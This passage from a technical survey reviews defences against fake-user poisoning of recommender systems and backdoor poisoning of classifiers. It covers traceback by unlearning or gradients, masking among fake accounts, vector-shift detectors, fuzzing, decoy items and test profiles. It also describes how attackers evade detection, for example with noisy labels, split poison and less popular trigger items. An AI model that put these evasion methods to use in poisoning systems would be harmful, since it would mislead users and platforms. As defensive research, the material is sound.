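L_direct is the loss on the deleted interactions. L_spillover covers every remaining interaction whose prediction changes because of the deletion. It is the total loss on those interactions before the deletion minus the total after it, with the parameters unchanged. In plain matrix factorization, L_spillover is zero because the model doesn't use the network of interactions to make predictions.

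These methods were designed to delete data that someone had already chosen, so a good match with the retrained model doesn't show that the same estimates would rank fake accounts above honest ones.

### How fake users hide each other's influence

Fake users in a group can mask one another, so that each account looks harmless while the others are still in place. In the running example, where T leads B by seven likes to five, removing one of T's accounts doesn't change the list, removing two produces a tie, and removing three returns B to the top. Leave-one-out therefore assigns each of the seven accounts zero effect on the list, although together they put T at the top.

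A platform can partly get around this by recording T's lead instead of the list. Removing a single account cuts the lead from two likes to one, so each account's effect is measurable. But in matrix factorization, even the score may barely change, as with the ten fakes in the table. The platform could also test larger groups, but there are far too many possible groups to try them all.

Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) proved in *UTrace* that exact retraining can fail completely in this situation. Suppose a model learns from a mixture of clean and poisoned data, where α is the share of clean data, and at least one setting of its parameters minimizes the loss on each of the two parts. Then, for every α strictly between 0 and 1, the settings that minimize the loss on the mixture are exactly those that minimize it on each part.

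The loss on a mixture of clean and poisoned data is a weighted average of the losses on the two parts, so it cannot fall below the weighted average of their minimums. A parameter setting reaches that value only if it minimizes both losses, whatever the weights are. If such a setting exists and two users hold the same poisoned data, removing one user changes only the weights. The retrained model has the same set of best settings, so the attack can still work. Removing both users reduces the weight on the poisoned data to zero, and the result no longer applies.

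The proof assumes that the model is flexible enough to fit both kinds of data and that the two kinds don't contradict each other. A backdoor attack on an image classifier can meet these conditions. The attack makes the model give the attacker's chosen label to any image with a certain mark, and clean images never contain that mark.

Recommenders meet the conditions less well, because the penalty on long vectors and honest ratings of the same item both counteract the fake ratings. In the table's last row, the effects of removing the ten users one at a time would add up to about 69% of the group's true effect on Anna's score. Without the 20 honest pop fans, they would add up to less than 3%. Masking is therefore likely to be worst for obscure items, which are also the easiest to promote.

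Masking also makes a partial clean-up unreliable. *Potion* (Schoepf, 2024) points out that even full retraining fails if some poison remains undiscovered, because the new model learns the same trigger from the remaining examples. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which removing a random half of the poisoned images and retraining did not eliminate a simple backdoor in an image classifier. A platform that deletes half of a group of fake accounts and sees no change in the recommendations can't conclude that the deleted accounts were honest.

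### Tracing a suspicious output to a group

Traceback starts from an output that looks wrong and works back to the data that caused it. The methods described here were tested on classifiers of images, text or malware, not on recommenders.

Rose and colleagues describe Poison Forensics as a method that treats all the training data as suspect and gradually rules out the benign parts. It groups training examples with similar gradients into clusters, then adjusts the model to unlearn one cluster. If the suspicious output persists, the method rules out that cluster. It repeats the process on the remaining data until it can rule out no more.

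In the running example, this method would clear B's five fans, since T still leads without them, and then C's four. Unlearning T's seven accounts together would change the output, so they would remain under suspicion. But the result depends on how the accounts are clustered. If the method split the seven into groups of two, two and three, removing either pair would only produce a tie. If T keeps its place in a tie, the method would wrongly clear those four accounts.

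Camel unlearns each user's data in turn, without clustering users first, and checks whether the wrong output disappears. Rose and colleagues found that this works well when all the poison is in one user's data and less well when it is spread across several users' data.

Both methods use approximate unlearning, which isn't the same as deletion. In the version Rose and colleagues analyse, further training pushes the model towards giving every label the same probability on the data being unlearned. This can reveal a poisoned user whom exact retraining would miss. Suppose four users hold equal shares of the poison, and a classifier with ten labels gives the attacker's label a probability near 1. In their simplified analysis, unlearning one poisoned user reduces that probability to about 0.78, while unlearning an honest user leaves it near 1.

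An attacker can exploit the difference by adding noise to the poisoned labels, so that the model never assigns a very high probability to the attacker's label. If that probability starts at 0.2, unlearning one of the four poisoned users lowers it only to 0.175, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

Gradient methods avoid removal altogether. GAS, an earlier method that UTrace builds on, asks whether training on an example would have pushed the model towards the suspicious output. During training, the system saves the model at several checkpoints. Afterwards it calculates, for each training example z,

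score(z) = Σ ηₜ · cos(gradient for z, gradient for the suspicious output)

The sum runs over the checkpoints t, and ηₜ is the learning rate at checkpoint t, which sets the size of the training steps. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

This is Rose and colleagues' remedy for duplicated poison. For a given saved model, an example's score doesn't depend on how many copies of it are in the training data. In the table's second row, the model fits the ten fakes so well that their gradients are tiny, but each gradient still points in the direction that raises Anna's score. The cosine ignores length, so all ten would stand out. But an honest pop fan who rated the song 5 would get the same score as a fake.

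UTrace averages these scores over each user's k highest-scoring examples to get one score per user. Averaging over all of a user's examples would hide a few poisoned ones among the normal ones. The same problem would arise with a fake profile of one target rating and many filler ratings, since the filler may have little direct connection with the target item's score.

Rose and colleagues tested UTrace against ten attacks on four datasets, usually with ten data owners, one to four of them malicious. The table shows the share of malicious owners that each method flagged on the CIFAR-10 image data, with thresholds meant to flag 0.1% of honest owners.

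| Attack | Unlearning, 1 malicious owner | UTrace, 1 malicious owner | Unlearning, 4 malicious owners | UTrace, 4 malicious owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (a visible mark) | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 95.5% |
| BadNets with noisy labels | 22.1% | 99.5% | 0% | 95.3% |
| Subpopulation (one kind of image) | 92.1% | 72.2% | 1.6% | 24.0% |
| Witches' Brew (subtle changes, true labels) | 25.0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
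| Sleeper Agent (subtle changes, true labels) | 79.4% | 35.3% | 9.4% | 0.2% |

UTrace performs much better than unlearning with noisy labels and with most groups of malicious owners, but not against Sleeper Agent. Both methods fail on the two subtle attacks when the poison is split among four owners, partly because of the threshold. In the subpopulation attack with four malicious owners, UTrace ranked them almost perfectly above the honest owners, but its threshold caught only 24% of the malicious ones. A platform could use this kind of ranking to decide which accounts to investigate first. Unlearning flagged 2.5% of honest owners in the BadNets test with one malicious owner, about 25 times the intended rate.

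The tests used an unusually demanding setting in which several servers train a model together without seeing anyone's data. Preparing UTrace for CIFAR-10 took 374 hours in the faster of two security settings, compared with 696 for Camel, and each traceback then took less than a minute. A platform that can read its own data would avoid most of that computing time. UTrace compresses each gradient to 64 numbers and used 50 checkpoints in this test, or 3,200 numbers per training example. Storing these for all the ratings in the Yelp data would take about 6.5 gigabytes.

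Moving from ten data owners to a platform's users would be a bigger obstacle. Each owner contributed about 5,000 images, and in the BadNets test with one malicious owner, about half of that owner's images were poisoned. A user of a recommender may have only a few dozen ratings, so a method would have much less data to compare. Even if the intended false-positive rate of 0.1% held, the method would falsely accuse a thousand of every million honest users. Traceback also needs an output that is known to be wrong, such as a mislabeled stop sign. A strange song on Anna's list may be one she would like.

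### Changing the suspicious output as well

Δ-Influence detects poisoned training images by altering one misclassified test image and measuring how each training image's influence on it changes. The paper reports that ordinary influence scores often fail to pick out poisoned images in deep networks. The method first calculates the influence of every training image on the original test image. It then gives the test image a random label, applies a blur, rotation or colour shift, and calculates the influences again. A poisoned training image's influence usually drops sharply, because the altered test image no longer matches the attack, while the influence of clean images shows no consistent trend. The method repeats this with many alterations and flags the training images whose influence drops sharply in nearly all of them.

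The tests covered three attacks on each of two image datasets, with 0.25% to 1% of the training images poisoned. After retraining without the flagged images, the attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in all six cases, compared with three cases for the best competing methods.

On CIFAR-10, the method found all 500 images poisoned with a barely visible pattern, but only 13.3% of the images it flagged were poisoned. It must therefore have flagged about 3,260 clean images, or 6.6% of all clean images. Leaving these out of training did the classifier little harm. A recommender could similarly leave some honest profiles out of training, but closing 6.6% of honest accounts would be unacceptable.

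Starting from more misclassified images makes the flagged set more precise. In a test on larger images with the BadNets attack, the share of flagged images that were poisoned rose from 49.0% when starting from one misclassified image to 66.7% when starting from five. A promotion attack on a recommender would supply many starting points, since the target item appears on many people's recommendation lists.

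Li and colleagues also found an attack in which masking was not an obstacle. In the Witches' Brew test on CIFAR-10, their method identified only 19.4% of the poisoned images, but retraining without the flagged images ended the attack. When they removed the other 80.6% instead, the attack still succeeded every time, so it depended on the small share the method had identified. When they started from a known poisoned training image instead of a misclassified one, they found only 8.4% of the poison, and removing those images did not stop the attack. If the same holds for recommenders, a platform that has caught one fake account may do better to trace back from the item that account promoted than to look for accounts that influence the recommender's response to it.

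Tracing a suspicious recommendation back to the accounts behind it appears to be largely untested on recommenders. *A Survey on Recommendation Unlearning*, by Li, Feng and colleagues (2024), divides unlearning into choosing what to remove, removing it and checking the result, and notes that most studies focus on removal. It also gives a reason to expect difficulties in recommenders. Removing an image from a classifier's training data takes away one independent record, but every rating connects a user to an item. The model can learn the same preference again from the remaining ratings of similar users, so even a correct removal may change less than a defender expects.

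### Testing a batch of new ratings

A platform can add new ratings to a copy of the model instead of removing old data, then measure how far an item's vector moves before deciding whether to keep the ratings. Shams and Leith (2023) do this with batches of ratings in *Attack Detection Using Item Vector Shift in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders*. Testing a batch together reduces the masking that hides single accounts.

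Let v be the item's current vector, and let the columns of X be the vectors of the users in the new batch, whose ratings of the item are y. If the users' vectors stay fixed, the item's vector moves by

A⁻¹X · (I + XᵀA⁻¹X)⁻¹ · (y − Xᵀv)

The last bracket is the surprise, the difference between the new ratings and the model's predictions, so the item's vector doesn't move if the model already predicted those ratings. As in the earlier formula for a single fake rating, A is the sum of xxᵀ over the vectors x of earlier raters, plus λI. The middle bracket accounts for how the new ratings themselves help limit how far the vector moves.

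In Anna's example, the fake pop fan rates the song 5 and the model predicts 0, so the error is 5. The middle bracket also equals 5 and A⁻¹X is (2, 0), so the song's vector moves by (2, 0) · 5/5, from (0, 0.5) to (2, 0.5). This update is exact, unlike the influence estimate of the reverse step, and requires no retraining.

The detector sorts users into groups with similar tastes and chooses one group at random as a reference. It measures the distance between the item's vector and the group's vector, then measures it again with the new batch included. If the distance grows by more than 0.07, the detector discards the batch. The accounts stay open and still receive recommendations, which limits the harm of a false alarm.

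Shams and Leith tested the item-vector method on two sets of MovieLens film ratings and a dense part of Netflix's data, usually with fake users making up 5% of the total. When the fakes gave the target film five stars, the method caught 84% to 100% of the fake batches. A detector based on principal component analysis caught none of the MovieLens fakes whose filler items came from the most popular 20% of films. Disguising fakes this way affects the item-vector method much less because it measures the effect of the ratings, and the filler matters only through the fake users' vectors.

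Attacks that give the target four stars instead of five are harder to detect. The detection rate for these attacks ranged from 60% to 100%, depending on the attack and the data. An older detector that compares an item's ratings with their predicted values caught between 3% and 84% of the same attacks. On the MovieLens data, the item-vector method had to discard about 35% of honest batches to catch nearly all the four-star attacks. It caught all the five-star attacks with a false-alarm rate below 10%.

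The random reference group is a weak point. In Anna's example, if the detector measures from the jazz listener's vector, (0, 1), the distance to the song grows from 0.5 to about 2.1, and the detector discards the fake rating. If it measures from the pop fans' vector, (2, 0), the distance shrinks from about 2.1 to 0.5, and the detector accepts the rating. Shams and Leith acknowledge that the choice of reference and threshold is crucial, and suggest using several references or adapting them over time.

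Each batch in their tests also seems to have been entirely fake or entirely honest. On a real platform, honest ratings would arrive alongside the fake ones and dilute the shift.

The detector failed when fake users made up less than 1% of the total. Shams and Leith argue that attacks this small barely move the item and so have little effect. This is plausible for the films they tested, which already had at least 20 to 25 honest ratings from each group of users, but much less convincing for obscure items. In the Yelp experiments described earlier, an attack of half that size was very effective. The average business there also has so few ratings that the detector would lack the starting data it needs for many of the easiest items to promote. Shams and Leith propose collecting the first ratings from trusted sources such as professional critics, or from randomly chosen users who are invited to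 rate the item, and leaving unsolicited ratings out of training until the item has enough.

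## Adding test users and decoy items

The item-vector test described above takes ratings that users have submitted and adds them to a copy of the model. A platform can also add ratings it has made up. Removing accounts reveals only the influence of existing users, whereas invented data can show, before an attacker tries anything, which items, users and algorithms are easiest to manipulate. It can also show how many fake users a detector misses, because the platform knows which accounts it invented.

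### Searching for the most disruptive ratings

Fuzzing is a software testing technique that feeds a program large numbers of unexpected inputs to see what goes wrong. Shriver, Elbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recommender System Stability with Influence-Guided Fuzzing*, applied it to recommenders trained on the MovieLens-100k film ratings. There are almost 8 million ways to add a single rating to this dataset, and testing each one requires retraining the recommender, so a purely random search would rarely find the worst one.

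Shriver and colleagues start with the recommender's normal top-ten lists and use them to estimate what drives the recommendations. For example, they measure a user's influence by counting the other people whose lists contain a film that user has rated, and the influence of a rating value, such as 4.5, by counting the recommended films whose average rating is close to it. They then choose 1, 10 or 100 small changes aimed at whatever looks most influential, retrain the recommender, and compare the new lists with the old ones. They repeat this with 100 different sets of changes for each setting.

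With a matrix factorization method called Funk SVD, adding ten ratings pushed the former top film out of the top ten for 44% of users. This is a stricter measure than a change in first place. The search had added random scores to films whose average rating was within 0.05 of the most influential value.

Shriver and colleagues describe this as more than 40,000 times the effect of ten ratings added at random. That multiple is unreliable because the random additions affected only 0.0011% of users on average, equivalent to one user in one of the 100 runs. The 44% is much more reliable and has a plausible explanation. The most influential rating value in Funk SVD was 5.0, and a film can average almost exactly 5 only if nearly everyone gave it the top rating, which usually means that few people have rated it. One random score will probably lower such an average a lot. If the same few films top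 many people's lists, ten ratings can be enough to remove them.

A tester may not know which algorithm a recommender uses. The experiment for this case rotated among four ways of choosing which ratings to add. The table shows the share of users whose top film dropped out of their top ten.

| Recommender | 10 random ratings | 10 chosen ratings | 100 random ratings | 100 chosen ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
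| User-based nearest neighbours | 0.3% | 3.6% | 3.1% | 25.8% |
| Item-based nearest neighbours | 0.2% | 0.02% | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| Matrix factorization (Funk SVD) | 0.001% | 13.1% | 5.3% | 76.9% |
| LightFM, which also uses film genres | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.8% |

The item-based recommender appears the most stable here only because the search was limited to adding ratings. Lowering the most influential user's existing ratings changed that system up to 13.4 times as much as lowering ratings at random. For LightFM, a hundred random ratings had no more effect than ten, so most of that 1.1% is probably variation between training runs.

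These tests add ratings to existing accounts, which an attacker normally can't do, and count films that disappear rather than a target item that rises, so they don't simulate an attack by fake users. A platform could adapt the method by adding entire fake profiles and measuring the hit ratio of each item. Retraining would take most of the time. Even on this small dataset, each retraining took over two minutes, compared with a few seconds to choose the ratings, so testing 100 sets of changes for a single setting would take more than three hours. Finding no weakness also proves little, whereas the certificates from Jia and colleagues cover every attack within their limits.

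### Training with invented users

A platform can also add fake users to its training data to make its recommender harder to manipulate. *Fight Fire with Fire* (Wu, Lian and colleagues, 2021) calls these ERM users, after empirical risk minimization, which means fitting a model to minimize its average error on the training data. The method estimates how each fake user would affect this error and looks for profiles that reduce it.

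Anna's example shows why extra users can help. One fake rating of 5 raised her predicted score for the obscure song from 0 to 4. Suppose the platform first adds four invented accounts with Anna's tastes that rate the song 1, the lowest score allowed and the closest to the model's prediction of 0. Her score is then 0.9, and the same fake rating raises it only to 1.7. But the invented accounts also hold back songs that deserve to rise. If ten honest pop fans rate the song 5, Anna's score would be 4.9 without the invented accounts and is 3.8 with them. (This is a simplification, since ERM users have whole profiles chosen to fit the data.)

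Wu and colleagues tested their method against five attacks on four datasets. They report that it improved robustness significantly more than other defences and, in most cases, also improved the recommender's predictions on new data. They also proved that the method raises an upper bound on robustness, a weaker result than a guaranteed minimum.

Fake users who are already in the data are harder to deal with. The survey *Robust Recommender System* (2023) notes that training with simulated attackers doesn't necessarily reduce the influence of real attackers already in the data, and describes ERM users as a way to counterbalance them. ERM users probably need the target item to have enough honest ratings. If ten fakes are the only pop fans who have rated a song, the model already predicts a score of almost 5, and an invented pop fan who fits the data well would also rate it highly.

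### Protecting the users who are easiest to move

An older form of adversarial training adds no users. It shifts the user and item vectors slightly during training and minimizes

loss(Θ) + λ · loss(Θ + Δ)

where Θ stands for all the vectors, Δ is the shift within a size limit that increases the loss the most, and λ sets how much the second part counts. The model therefore has to work even when its vectors are slightly wrong. Wu and colleagues object that small shifts in the vectors don't match the way poisoning works, because fake users change the training data.

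Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Shortest Plank*, kept this approach but varied the size of the shift from user to user. To see which honest users an attack reaches, they first checked each user's top 50 recommendations for a target item ten times during 300 passes through the training data. Most users never had one, and almost none had one at every check. Most affected users moved in and out of the affected group several times, so a fixed list of vulnerable users would soon be out of date.

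The users at greatest risk were those whose histories the model fitted best, as measured by a low training loss. A model that has learned a person's tastes in detail can also learn the false link between those tastes and the target item. The method, called VAT, is therefore meant to apply larger shifts to users with low losses. (The formula printed in the paper gives users with below-average losses smaller shifts, so it probably contains a sign error.)

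In the experiments, fake users made up 1% of the total, and the targets were five unpopular items. The table shows the average share of honest users with a given target in their top 50. Gowalla is a dataset of visits to places, and Rev and DP are optimised attacks.

| Data and recommender | Attack | No defence | Equal shifts | VAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla, matrix factorization | Random | 0.148% | 0.201% | 0.121% |
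| Gowalla, matrix factorization | DP | 0.201% | 0.034% | 0.028% |
| Yelp2018, LightGCN | Bandwagon | 1.286% | 1.052% | 0.694% |
| Yelp2018, LightGCN | Rev | 1.761% | 1.139% | 0.927% |

In the last row, VAT reduces the number of honest users an average target reaches from about 560 to about 290. Zhang and colleagues report an average reduction of 21.53%, but they measure it against the best competing defence in each test. The reduction compared with no defence is often much larger.

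VAT also made recommendations more accurate. On unpoisoned data with matrix factorization, a measure of how often the top 20 recommendations included items people had actually chosen rose from 11.4% to 13.4% on Gowalla, from 3.8% to 4.1% on Yelp2018 and from 1.20% to 1.26% on the MIND news data. Adversarial training with equal shifts reached 13.1% on Gowalla, so most of the gain there came from adversarial training in general. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to less overfitting, meaning the model relies less on accidental details of the training data.

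Some defences made attacks more effective. With LightGCN on Yelp2018, a defence that discards interactions that look like noise increased the share of honest users reached by the Rev attack from 1.8% to 6.0%. A platform should therefore test each defence against several kinds of simulated attack before using it.

### Relying on neighbours or early training losses

Xu, Wu and Lian (2023), in *Toward Robust Recommendation via Real-time Vicinal Defense*, leave the original training unchanged and adjust the model just before each recommendation. The system finds the users whose vectors are closest to the current user's, trains the model a little further on their data, and produces the recommendations. It then restores the original model for the next user. They report that this made targeted attacks less effective on four datasets without lowering accuracy, and that it worked even better when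 combined with other defences.

The method relies on most neighbours being honest. Xu and colleagues assume about 3% fake users overall and expect even fewer among each person's neighbours. However, attackers try to get close to many honest users. In the earlier example, where ten fakes and twenty honest pop fans share Anna's vector, a third of these neighbours are fake. The adjusted model is mathematically guaranteed to nearly match the best fit to the neighbours' data, but that fit is itself poisoned if many of the neighbours are fake. The proof also assumes a convex loss, which means training can't get stuck in a local minimum worse than the best one. The loss in matrix factorization isn't convex when user and item vectors are fitted together.

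*Trust-GRS* (Mu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looks for fake users by how quickly the model learns their data. In tests of nine attacks on LightGCN, loss fell faster on fake data than on real data early in training, perhaps because the fake profiles resembled each other. In one test, the 0.5% of data with the lowest loss was entirely fake, and the lowest 5% was 81% fake. Deleting low-loss data still left enough fake data for the attack to work, and larger deletions reduced the recommender's performance by up to 41%.

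Trust-GRS therefore uses the lowest-loss 0.5% of users only to identify the target items. After five passes through the data, it checks which items these users have in common and gives each item a score from 0 to 1. Items that score above a threshold, normally 0.6, count as targets. A user's suspicion score is the average score of all the items in their profile. Trust-GRS then trains the recommender with less weight on suspicious users and items.

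The tests used 5% fake users and five unpopular target items. Without a defence, the targets' hit ratio in top-50 lists ranged from 0.04% to 1.3% across twelve attacks and three datasets. Trust-GRS reduced it to zero every time. On recommenders trained to spread the vectors apart, the undefended ratio reached 9.5%, and Trust-GRS again reduced it to zero. Three of the strongest attacks on the MovieLens-1M data succeeded at a threshold of 0.8 but not at 0.6. However, lowering the threshold reduced recommendation quality by up to 31%.

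Mu and colleagues report that the method does little harm to recommendations when the data contain no fake users. But their formula always gives the highest-ranked item a score of 1, so the method will treat at least one item as a target even then. This might not show up in the average quality of recommendations, though the seller of that item would notice. An attacker might also use the method against a competitor by creating fake users who praise the competitor's product.

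VAT treats a low loss as a sign that an honest user needs protection, while Trust-GRS treats it as a sign that the user is fake. Both can be right, because Trust-GRS uses only the loss from the first few passes and VAT adjusts its shifts throughout training. A low loss on its own is therefore poor evidence against an account.

### Planting fakes to test a detector

A platform can estimate how many fake users its detector misses by adding known fakes to a copy of its data. If it adds 100 and the detector finds 80 of them, the estimated detection rate for fakes of this type is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 71% to 87%.

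The detection rate for planted fakes gives a correct estimate of the number of real ones only if the detector finds both equally easily. Suppose the same detector has found 80 of 100 planted fakes and 400 real fake users, which investigators have confirmed. If it also finds 80% of real fakes, there are 500 in total and 100 remain hidden. If it finds just 20%, there are 2,000 and it has missed 1,600. The platform would see the same detections in both cases. Planting more fakes of the same type would narrow the confidence interval but wouldn't reveal that the detector finds real fakes less often.

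Experiments with known attacks show that results for one type of fake user can carry over badly to another. Zhang and colleagues trained GraphRfi, a recommender with a built-in detector, on fake users with random profiles. On Gowalla, it reduced the reach of random attacks on LightGCN from 0.23% to 0.10% of honest users, but bandwagon attacks reached 0.71% with the defence and 0.64% without it. AntiFU, which also learns from predefined attacks, eliminated five of the twelve attacks that Mu and colleagues tried on MovieLens-1M but had no effect on one other.

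Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Recommendation from Adaptive Fraudster Detection*, designed an attack that GraphRfi failed to stop. They trace the weakness to GraphRfi's need for accounts correctly labelled as fake or honest, which are hard to obtain. But good results can sometimes carry over, as they did for the language-model detector SemanticShield.

A platform should therefore plant several types of fake user and report a separate detection rate for each. Copies of fake accounts it has already caught would be realistic, but they would all resemble accounts it knows how to catch. The platform also can't measure its false positive rate from planted fakes, since nobody knows which of the other flagged accounts are honest.

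Planting is just as useful for testing removal-based methods. The platform can invent a group of accounts that promotes a chosen item, hide the group in a copy of the data, and check whether traceback leads from the item to the group. Repeating this with groups of different sizes would show how small an attack can be before the method misses it, and how often masking hides the accounts.

### Decoy items

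Decoy items can attract attackers' actual fake accounts, instead of test users invented for an experiment. A decoy is an item that honest users have no reason to choose, such as a silent song by a non-existent artist. Adding one to a live platform shows which accounts choose it.

Simply waiting for fake users to pick a decoy won't catch many of them. Suppose a platform adds 100 decoys to a catalogue of 25,229 items. A fake user who picks 40 filler items at random has about a 15% chance of picking at least one decoy. An attacker who uses popular items as filler will never pick one. Honest users also click on decoys by accident or out of curiosity. If one in 10,000 honest users does this on a platform with 999,000 honest users and 1,000 random-filler fakes, the platform will flag about 150 fake users and 100 honest ones.

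Paying for fake engagement avoids this problem. In *Paying for Likes?*, De Cristofaro, Friedman and colleagues (2014) set up 13 empty Facebook pages called "Virtual Electricity". In each page's description, they wrote that the page wasn't real and asked visitors not to like it. They promoted five pages with Facebook advertisements, at up to $6 a day for 15 days. They ordered 1,000 likes for each of the other eight from four like farms (companies that sell likes), at prices from $14.99 to $190. They checked the pages for new likes every two hours.

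Two of the eight orders produced nothing, although the researchers had paid in advance. The other six brought 4,453 likes and the advertisements 1,769, or 6,222 in total. (The 2014 paper gives a total of 6,292, but its own figures for the individual pages add up to 6,222, the total in the follow-up study *Measuring, Characterizing, and Detecting Facebook Like Farms* (2017).)

Three of the farms delivered their likes in short bursts. For one order, more than 700 accounts liked the page within four hours. The fourth farm, BoostLikes, spread its likes over the 15 days, much like the advertisements did. Its accounts with public friend lists had a median of 850 friends, and many of its accounts were friends with each other. BoostLikes accounts had liked a median of 63 pages, compared with 34 for a random sample of Facebook users and 1,200 to 1,800 for accounts from the other farms. A detector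 that looks for bursts or excessive liking would have caught the other three farms and probably missed BoostLikes.

The study also roughly shows how many of these accounts Facebook was catching. A month later, the accounts responsible for 74 of the 4,453 purchased likes (1.7%) had been terminated. Only one of those 74 likes came from BoostLikes, which had delivered 621. Facebook may have discounted suspicious likes without closing the accounts, so its true detection rate could have been higher.

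De Cristofaro and colleagues argue that most of the likes from Facebook's advertisements were also fake, because the users who gave them had liked far more pages than usual and ignored the notice. This is less certain than it is for the purchased likes, since some real people may click on almost anything. The study didn't measure whether any of the likes changed Facebook's recommendations.

The same farms' accounts turned up on more than one decoy, and 213 accounts liked pages promoted by two supposedly separate farms. On a music platform, buying a batch of plays could reveal accounts that the seller also uses for other customers. The platform could then look for obscure songs that many of these accounts play. Those songs are possible targets, though the accounts probably also play unrelated music to look normal.

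Researchers have used other kinds of bait to catch spammers. The survey *Online Social Deception and Its Countermeasures for Trustworthy Cyberspace* (2020) describes artificial profiles on LinkedIn and Xing meant to catch attackers who sent friend requests to a company's staff. In another study, a more elaborate decoy attracted spammers 26 times faster than an ordinary one. These studies concern spam and social networks, so their capture rates are weak evidence of how well decoys would catch fake users who mainly rate items.

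### Effects on real users

Invented data can itself poison a recommender. The Yelp experiments showed that a few dozen fakes can put a business in front of many people, so a test of this size on the live platform would mislead real customers and displace competing businesses. The fakes rarely need to be live, since a platform can add them to a copy of the data, train a separate recommender on it, and calculate the recommendation lists without showing them to anyone.

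Decoys have to be live, but the platform can keep them out of recommendations and exclude all interactions with them from the main recommender's training data. Otherwise, purchased plays could push a decoy into honest users' recommendations, and those who clicked on it would look suspicious. To measure the effect of the purchased plays, the platform can train a separate copy of the recommender with those plays included and check the decoy's hit ratio there. The fake accounts' other activity still reaches the main recommender, and a large order might bring in accounts that would otherwise have stayed away. Accounts run by outside auditors also add interactions to the training data, and the auditors usually can't exclude them.

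Consent is harder to deal with. *Online Social Deception and Its Countermeasures for Trustworthy Cyberspace* points out that fake social-network accounts used as bait deceive everyone else on the network, not just attackers. A notice like the one on the Facebook pages reduces this deception and discourages honest users from choosing the decoy. But it could also warn off an attacker whose software reads item descriptions, and language models have made it much easier for software to do this.

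De Cristofaro and colleagues couldn't ask the account holders for consent before collecting their public friend lists and page likes. They encrypted the data, published only aggregate results and had a legal team approve the study. They also acknowledged the ethical problem of paying like farms, though no single order cost more than $190. A platform that studies accounts on its own service doesn't have to collect anything new, but it can act on what it finds. Closing an account because of one click on a decoy could punish someone who was only curious. Using the click only as a reason to investigate further would limit that harm.

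## Giving test profiles to a trained recommender

Planting users in the training data means retraining the recommender for every test. It is quicker to leave the trained model unchanged, give it an invented user history, called a test profile, and see what it recommends. A platform can run many of these tests in the time one retraining takes. Outsiders can run a few on a live service using their own accounts.

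### Two histories that differ in one item

A paired test uses two test profiles that are alike except for one item, i. The tester gives both to the recommender and records how much the score of another item, t, changes. The change may depend on the rest of the history, so the tester repeats the comparison with many histories and takes the average:

effect(i → t) = (1/n) · Σ [score of t for hₖ with i − score of t for hₖ without i]

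Here h₁ to hₙ are n histories, preferably copied from real users, that contain neither i nor t. A positive effect means that choosing i leads the recommender to promote t. Adding i also makes the history longer, which might change the scores by itself. The tester can avoid this by comparing each history that includes i with a copy that has a neutral item in the same position.

Pairing reduces noise here, as it does for training runs. If the score of t has a standard deviation of 2 across histories but the change caused by i has a standard deviation of only 0.5, the average change over 100 pairs has a standard error of 0.05. Comparing two unrelated sets of 100 histories would give a standard error of about 0.28.

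Matrix factorization has no vector for an invented user, so the system keeps the item vectors fixed and computes the user vector that best fits the invented history. In the earlier example, a fake account moved the target song's vector from (0, 0.5) to (2, 0.5). Suppose the first test profile contains one jazz record, with the vector (0, 2) and a rating of 4. With λ at 1, the user vector is (0, 1.6), and the target song's score is 0.8. The second profile adds a chart hit with the vector (2, 0) and a rating of 5. The user vector becomes (2, 1.6), and the song's score rises to 4.8. Before the attack, the song would have scored 0.8 with either profile, so the poisoning accounts for the entire 4-point increase.

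Unpoisoned songs can have such links too. If 20 pop fans had each rated another song 5, adding the chart hit to a test profile would raise that song's score by about 4.9, which is more than it raises the poisoned song's score. A large effect is therefore only a reason to look more closely.

In this small model, chart hits with the same vector have the same effect on the target song, so no single hit stands out. A link between one particular item and the target can appear only in a model that can represent it, such as one that counts how often two items occur together or reads a history in order. Order can also matter. In the generative recommenders described at the start, the test histories ended in the trigger, so a tester would have to put i last.

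### How a recommender acquires a trigger item

A trigger item is one whose presence in a profile makes a poisoned recommender promote the target item. Attackers may create one because it is hard to promote an item directly to users whose tastes are far from it. The attack in *IndirectAD* promotes a more appealing trigger item and puts it in the same fake profiles as the target. Recommenders treat items that share an audience as related, so the trigger's appeal helps the target get recommended.

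On Amazon book data, the attack used ten fake users to put the target item into the top 20 for 1.14% of the people it aimed at, a group with similar tastes. An older attack with ten fake users reached none of them. Most of the hit ratios for this group are multiples of about 0.095%, which suggests that the group had about 1,050 people and that the newer attack reached 12 of them. When the newer attack aimed at a random third of all users, it reached 0.40% of them. The older attack reached none in that comparison but 0.31% in a later test that appears to use the same settings, so the size of the newer attack's advantage is uncertain.

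The attack was hard to detect by inspection. A common score for a detector is the AUC, the probability that it ranks a random fake user as more suspicious than a random honest one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The graph detector CBS scored at most 0.22, so it usually ranked the fakes as less suspicious than honest users. A detector that checks how often the items in a profile occur together elsewhere reached 0.72. When only 30% of the fake profiles contained both items, its score fell to 0.61, about the same as for the older attack.

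The paper did not try paired test profiles, but they have the advantage of testing for the link between the two items, which the attack needs. An attacker can weaken this link by putting both items in fewer profiles, but that also weakens the attack, and in the detection test it reduced the hit ratio from 0.74% to 0.40%. An attacker might get around a paired test by using several trigger items, each with a modest effect.

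### Searching 100 million pairs

A catalogue of 10,000 items has about 100 million ordered pairs of trigger and target. Computing time is not the main obstacle for the platform itself, because each test profile yields the scores of all items at once. Adding each item in turn to 100 histories takes about a million test profiles, which at a millisecond each is less than 20 minutes.

With 100 million results, a Bonferroni correction that keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% would require the platform to ignore every effect smaller than about 6.1 standard errors. This would remove the flukes but still leave the legitimate links between items. If every item has just 100 others that go well with it, there are a million such links.

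The platform therefore has to choose which pairs to examine. It can start with targets that have few ratings or have risen suddenly, and with triggers that are popular. The *IndirectAD* experiments offer some support for starting with popular triggers. When the trigger was restricted to the 500 most popular of 20,679 books, the attack kept 95.5% of its effect. Fifty suspicious targets and 500 popular items make 25,000 pairs. An attacker who knows about this search can pick a less popular trigger, though the attack would probably be less effective.

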